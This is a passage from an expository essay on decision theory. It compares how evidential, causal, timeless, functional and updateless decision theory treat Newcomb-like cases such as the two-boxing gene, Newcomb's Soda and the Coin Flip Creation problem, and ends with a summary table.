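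Neal then considers predictors who sort people by ordinary characteristics, such as education or brain volume, and use statistics on how each group chooses. Such a predictor could plausibly be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, without any exotic technology. He argues that the agent should take both boxes. If she knew exactly which common causes linked her choice to the prediction, two-boxing would clearly be better. This is true whatever those causes are, so she does not need to know them.

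The philosopher John Pollock had made a similar argument about a predictor who bases his predictions on a gene. He argued that if the agent could take a genetic test, she would take both boxes whatever the result, so she should do the same without paying $500 for the test. Ahmed disagrees because, after the test, her choice is no longer evidence about the box.

Neal suggests that an agent who follows EDT would pay for such a test in his lesion case, but in Oesterheld's case she would refuse it even if it were free. Suppose that 45% of the population has the gene and that taking the test is no evidence of having it. If she takes the test, she will choose both boxes afterwards, so she can expect 0.55 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $551,000. If she skips the test and takes one box, she can expect $1,000,000, since nobody who takes one box has the gene. Ahmed's reply explains why her choice would change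 after the test, but turning down free, relevant information is still odd.

Neal's answer is different for a predictor who is almost never wrong. He thinks that this would require a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts, and he assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. The agent then cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she gives each a probability of one half and wants the real person to get the money either way. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, so the expected causal gain is

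0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

CDT itself now takes one box. Oesterheld stipulated that his Omega runs no simulation, so this reason for one-boxing is missing from his case.

### Other cases against EDT

Oesterheld had believed that almost everyone took the smoking lesion to refute EDT. When Unknowns disagreed that it was a refutation, Oesterheld asked where he should look for one instead. Unknowns said they had not "seen any real refutation of EDT".

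Wells offers one in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems pointless. There is also a light, which depends partly on the coin and partly on a prediction of whether she will pay. If the predictor is perfect, the average outcomes, given what she sees and does, are:

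| | Pays for the box | Takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Paying is better news whether the light is on or off, so an evidential agent who looks at the light will pay. Before looking, she would rather take the box for free, because that is worth $1,000 on average and paying loses $2,000. She therefore gives up $2,000 to choose without seeing the light, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

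One defence of EDT is that the evidential agent loses only because she cannot commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causal agent cannot commit either, yet does better. Isaacs and Levinstein are less troubled when an agent pays to avoid information, because the payment protects her from a later choice that she expects to regret. They want a case where paying gets the agent nothing except better news.

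In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a coloured light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever it is red, he can pay $1 to make it red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he will always make the same choice when he sees red.

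John now sees a red light. If he does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, some red lights come from a rigged device, so seeing one is weaker evidence of tails. Weighting each possible red light by its probability lowers his confidence to about 87%. If he cares enough about avoiding torture, he should pay according to EDT, although paying has no effect on the coin or on what the kidnappers do.

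CDT and functional decision theory both imply that he should keep his dollar. Functional decision theory recommends whichever output of his decision procedure would have the best results. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore consider this case a better test than Newcomb's problem, where functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, but without treating good news as a reason to act.

The result depends on how John should update his beliefs when he does not know which round it is, which is disputed. On one view, when he sees red he learns only that the light is red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not, so EDT also recommends keeping the dollar. If that view is wrong, Oesterheld's defence of the medical cases does not apply to John's case, because no gene or lesion influences his choice.

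## How timeless, functional and updateless decision theory treat the same cases

Timeless decision theory (TDT) gives a reason to one-box that doesn't apply to the medical cases. Oesterheld's argument therefore depends partly on whether that reason applies to the two-boxing gene.

### A node for the agent's computation

Yudkowsky begins with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. You have checked every transistor, and no signal can pass between the calculators in time. You haven't done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of one half.

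In an ordinary causal diagram, any match between the screens would come from their shared history, such as the factory that made them. Because you already know exactly how both calculators are built, the screens are independent in such a diagram. The probability that both show 669,186 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it should be 0.5, because working calculators agree. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents your uncertainty about the arithmetic, and he warns against reading it as an invisible object that pushes on the calculators.

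He then treats the agent's decision in the same way. Andy is a mind running on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies him, runs the copy through the choice, and fills box B if the copy takes one box. The real Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The diagram has a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to his own. Andy evaluates each possible output:

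- If the computation outputs "one box", the copy takes one box, box B is full, and Andy gets $1,000,000.
- If it outputs "two boxes", the copy takes both, box B is empty, and Andy gets $1,000.

So Andy takes one box. In an earlier post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summed up the rule as choosing as though you control the logical output of your computation. Andy's choice and his copy's are logically dependent, although neither causes the other. A CDT agent cuts the arrow into Andy's physical act but leaves the copy's choice unchanged, so she imagines the same computation giving two different answers. When a predictor uses only an approximate model, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and allows for error, a solution he calls "somewhat ad-hoc".

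### Why the timeless agent chews gum

Nobody simulates the agent in the gum case, but Yudkowsky asks how chewing gum could stay correlated with the CGTA gene once people have read the studies. If everyone followed CDT, all the readers would chew, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore supposes that people without the gene follow EDT with no tickle defence and avoid gum, while carriers follow another theory, X, and chew it.

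In his diagram, the gene determines which computation a person runs, but doesn't affect what either computation outputs. Suppose a carrier named Louie asks what would happen if X, the computation carriers run, output "abstain". All the carriers would abstain and still have the gene, and their death rate would rise from 89% to 99%. Abstaining would also stop being a sign of lacking the gene, since everyone would do it. So Louie chews. He accepts that chewing is evidence that he has the gene, but denies that a different output from X would make him less likely to have it.

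This gene works much like the one Oesterheld describes, because it influences which decision theory a person follows. If Omega left box B empty for every carrier, the same reasoning would favour taking both boxes.

The story has a weakness, however. Anyone who knows which theory she follows can work out whether she has the gene, so her act gives her no further evidence about it. An agent who knew that she followed evidential decision theory would know that she lacks CGTA, and she would chew the gum too. Yudkowsky avoids this result only by supposing that the evidential agents don't use what they know about themselves.

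Yudkowsky accepts that once an agent notices a desire, acting on it can give her no further evidence about her medical condition, but an agent who cannot detect her own desires needs Eells's more elaborate defence. She makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, reconsiders, and repeats this until her choice settles. Yudkowsky objects that she may have to revise the probabilities of her own decisions sharply, and that the process may never end. Eells's defence also supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist might therefore use it only in the chewing-gum case, but Yudkowsky asks what would justify treating the two cases differently.

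### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky's paper also contains a case very close to the two-boxing gene. In Newcomb's Soda, subjects in a clinical trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random, and then choose an ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Of the earlier subjects who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda. An evidential agent calculates:

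- Chocolate: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

She eats chocolate. A causal or timeless agent keeps the probability of the chocolate soda at one half and eats vanilla, because vanilla has an expected value of 501,000 and chocolate has one of 500,000.

Like Oesterheld's case, Yudkowsky's soda problem combines Newcomb's prizes with a hidden biological cause that the agent cannot detect by introspection. But Yudkowsky wanted readers to share the causal intuition, while Oesterheld hoped they would one-box. Yudkowsky tried both the soda problem and Newcomb's problem on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them took one box in Newcomb's problem, but all four ended up choosing vanilla in the soda problem. The sample is very small, but it shows that someone can one-box without following EDT.

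Yudkowsky also uses the soda problem to argue that Newcomb's problem and the medical cases differ in structure. A CDT agent would bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her, because this would cause the predictor to fill box B. Before drinking the soda, she would see no reason to bind herself to eat chocolate. An EDT agent would bind herself to eat vanilla, since a commitment made before the random assignment is no evidence of which soda she will get. After drinking the soda, she would prefer chocolate, although her payoff doesn't depend on when she decides. Yudkowsky regards this as an inconsistency in EDT.

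That charge doesn't apply to the two-boxing gene, because an agent can't commit before she has her genes. If she commits today, the gene may already influence the commitment, so an evidential agent would commit to one box and later be happy to take it. A CDT agent would refuse to commit to one box even before Omega tests her DNA, since the commitment would not change the DNA. By Yudkowsky's test, Oesterheld's case therefore belongs with the medical ones.

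*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends the evidential choice, chocolate. Let p be the probability that a soda leads to the matching ice cream. Chocolate is worth 1,000,000p and vanilla 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000, so chocolate is better whenever p exceeds 0.5005. If p is 0.999999, an agent who always eats chocolate would make almost $1 trillion over a million rounds, by the post's calculation, while one who always eats vanilla would make about $1 billion. The post also includes a challenge to causal theorists to say whether they would still eat vanilla if p were exactly 1 and, if not, why such a tiny change should matter.

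The million-round comparison conflicts with the random assignment. An agent who played a million times would drink the chocolate soda about half the time. If she ate chocolate ice cream in every round, the correlation would disappear, and she would make $1 billion less than if she had always eaten vanilla. The evidentialist can reply that the sodas would prevent her from choosing the same flavour every time, but then she could not follow either of the strategies being compared.

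The post answers the charge of inconsistency by distinguishing two cases. If only one subject commits in advance, the earlier subjects' choices don't help predict hers, and she should commit to vanilla. If everyone commits and the correlation still holds, she should commit to chocolate. Random assignment is a problem here too, because commitments made beforehand could match the sodas only by chance.

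The same post includes a closer precursor of the two-boxing gene, the A,B-Game. Omega, who is always right, says that everyone who presses button A has a gene that gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and that everyone who presses B has a gene that leads to fatal cancer at about 40. The post recommends pressing A, even if it requires a considerable sacrifice. One commenter objected that Omega could be this accurate only by selecting suitable players, manipulating their answers or manipulating their genes, and that a player would have reason to press A only in the last case.

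### The smoking lesion in functional decision theory

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent also chooses the output of a computation, her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence". Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so when she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that box B is empty. A lesion contains no model of her choices, so she keeps the probability of cancer the same when she compares smoking with abstaining. She therefore smokes, as a CDT agent does. FDT and CDT differ only when something else also computes the agent's decision function.

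Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that the tickle defence gives a version of EDT that smokes, but they argue that EDT has the same weakness in cases where the defence doesn't help, such as XOR blackmail. In this case, a predictor finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if either she has termites or she would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is a sign that she has no termites. No hidden condition influences her choice, so there is no tickle for her to notice. An FDT agent refuses, because her policy affects when she gets letters but not whether she has termites.

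By this standard, Omega's DNA test resembles the lesion, unless the gene amounts to a model of how the agent reasons. A single gene that merely correlates with two-boxing would not be such a model, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes in Oesterheld's case.

### Can a study stand in for a simulation?

Oesterheld had guessed that TDT would recommend taking both boxes, but a commenter on *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* suggested that the study could stand in for the missing simulation if its subjects had the same information as the agent and reasoned as she does. A TDT agent probably has whatever gene leads people to follow TDT. Whether that is a one-boxing or two-boxing gene depends on what TDT recommends in this problem, so by taking one box, she would make it a one-boxing gene. The commenter leaned towards one-boxing for this reason.

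Oesterheld had considered this idea and rejected it, because the studies in the ordinary medical cases could then also count as simulations. He asked whether going that far would make TDT collapse into EDT. The commenter answered that the two theories would be very similar whenever the evidence concerned the unknown output of the agent's own decision process. EDT requires only that the act be a sign of being on the "winning team", while TDT also requires that being on that team be identical to taking that act.

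The commenter's argument is missing a step. If TDT agents take one box, this changes which genes a study would find among two-boxers, but it puts money in box B only if Omega uses such findings to decide which gene to check.

### Which gene does Omega check?

Wei Dai addresses that step in his analysis. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which treats the agent as an algorithm that receives her memories and sensory data as input and must choose an output. A UDT agent looks for the policy that is best as judged before she receives any of that input.

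In his comment on Oesterheld's post, Dai compares two possibilities, only one of which is logically consistent. In the first, UDT agents take one box, so the genes that correlate with two-boxing belong to people who have certain compulsions or follow other decision procedures. In the second, UDT agents take both boxes, so the genes that lead people to follow UDT also correlate with two-boxing. Which possibility is better depends on how Omega chooses the gene.

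Suppose Omega picks a gene at random from the whole human genome and fills the boxes of everyone who lacks it, and the gene happens to correlate with two-boxing. The UDT agents' policy has no effect on which gene Omega picks, so the number of full boxes is the same whether they one-box or two-box. Taking both boxes gives each of them an extra $1,000.

Now suppose that Omega looks for the most common gene correlated with two-boxing. Imagine 1,000 players, of whom 300 have a gene that makes them follow UDT, 200 have a gene that compels them to take both boxes, and the other 500 take one box. If the UDT agents take both boxes, theirs is the most common two-boxing gene, and they get $1,000 each. If they take one box, Omega checks for the compulsion gene instead, so they get $1,000,000 each and the number of full boxes rises from 700 to 800.

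Dai thought that the random version was closer to the medical cases, where it is a coincidence that one gene affects both gum-chewing and the throat. No one searched for the gum-chewers' gene in order to give its carriers abscesses. He suggested that people feel drawn to one-boxing in Oesterheld's case because they assume that Omega does search for the gene.

Oesterheld objected that his Omega always reads the two-boxing gene, just as the body always reads CGTA. If Omega mostly looked at unrelated genes, he doubted the case would be Newcomblike. He also suggested that UDT agents might refuse gum and thereby change whether they carry CGTA.

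He is right that a random draw isn't essential. Omega could check the same stretch of DNA every time, and UDT agents would still do better to take both boxes, as long as their choices had no influence on which stretch it was. "The two-boxing gene" can be a name for a particular gene or a description of whichever gene correlates with two-boxing. Oesterheld told Dai that the description was "more or less" what he had in mind. In that case a UDT agent can take one box and still chew gum, because CGTA causes abscesses whether or not it correlates with chewing. Someone who accepts Dai's analysis would therefore reject the inference from one-boxing in the gene case to refusing the gum.

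### The Coin Flip Creation problem

Johannes Treutlein tried to remove this ambiguity in *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017). In his Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega tells you that it created you and flipped a coin on the day you were born. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you someone who would take only the opaque box in this problem, and put $1,000,000 in it. If it landed tails, Omega made you someone who would take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega determined your choice. It might have given you a particular decision theory or added a fixed rule to your brain.

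An evidential agent treats taking one box as conclusive evidence that the coin landed heads, so she expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing. CDT and TDT agents keep the probability of heads at one half, because the coin flip is neither an effect of their decision nor a copy of their computation. They therefore expect $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing.

In the second version, Omega flips the coin and creates you as before, but then simulates your decision and fills the box accordingly. Treutlein thinks that UDT would probably recommend taking one box here. He finds this odd, because the correlation between your choice and your payoff is the same in both versions. The versions would differ only if Omega failed to shape your choice, in which case the money would still match the coin in the first version but would match your actual choice in the second.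 That difference matters in logical decision theories even though the failure never occurs.

A commenter objected that the problem separates what people do from what they decide. Suppose three gurus teach CDT, EDT and a logical decision theory respectively, and each raises one heads child and one tails child. The tails child who learned EDT tries to take one box but somehow ends up with both. Each guru has one rich pupil and one poor one, so learning EDT isn't what made the heads children rich. Treutlein replied that Omega might instead act on a child's convictions, so that a tails child would never accept the argument for one-boxing. This restores the link between reasoning and action, but the coin then also determines which theory each child accepts, so the one-boxers' success is still poor evidence that their theory is better.

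Commenters also disagreed with Treutlein about UDT. Treutlein thought that a UDT agent would ignore the coin's influence on her and take both boxes in the first version. One commenter argued that a selfish UDT agent would take one box, because she can prove from the description that one-boxing implies a full box, while an altruistic one would be indifferent. Another argued that the agent's choice determines which of the two worlds she inhabits, since Omega would have put a different agent in the other. Treutlein answered that the same reasoning should lead her to abstain from smoking in the smoking lesion, and that UDT might then be equivalent to an updateless form of EDT.

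*No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along*, a reply published in March 2022, called the problem irrelevant. A commenter on Treutlein's post defends FDT's recommendation to take both boxes. The commenter argues that if the coin landed tails, Omega made you a two-boxer, so you could not have followed EDT, and you get only $1,000 because of the coin. If it landed heads, Omega made you something other than an ordinary FDT agent. This explains why FDT agents end up poor, but it also makes their decision "redundant", in the commenter's word, and therefore a poor test of any theory.

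An essay from August 2021 uses Oesterheld's case to question whether one-boxing requires a simulation. If a predictor could be accurate by reading genes or observing similar people, one-boxing might be right even though the agent could not be a simulation. But according to the essay, one-boxing is most convincing when the agent could practise with play money, choose for any reason she liked, and find that the predictor was right every time. The essay adds that the smoking lesion's correlation probably would not survive such practice. The two-boxing gene seems to have the same problem, because an agent could alternate between one box and two while her DNA stayed the same.

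The table assumes that the act still gives the evidential agent new evidence. The FDT entries for the soda and gene cases extend FDT's treatment of the smoking lesion.

| Case | EDT | CDT | TDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a simulation | One box | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion or chewing gum | Abstain | Smoke or chew | Smoke or chew | Smoke or chew | Smoke or chew (disputed) |
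| Newcomb's Soda | Chocolate | Vanilla | Vanilla | Vanilla | Vanilla (disputed) |
| Two-boxing gene, fixed or randomly picked | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes (disputed) | Two boxes | Two boxes (disputed) |
| Two-boxing gene, commonest correlated gene | One box | Two boxes | Disputed | Disputed | One box |
| Coin Flip Creation, first version | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | Disputed |
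| Coin Flip Creation, with simulation | One box | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
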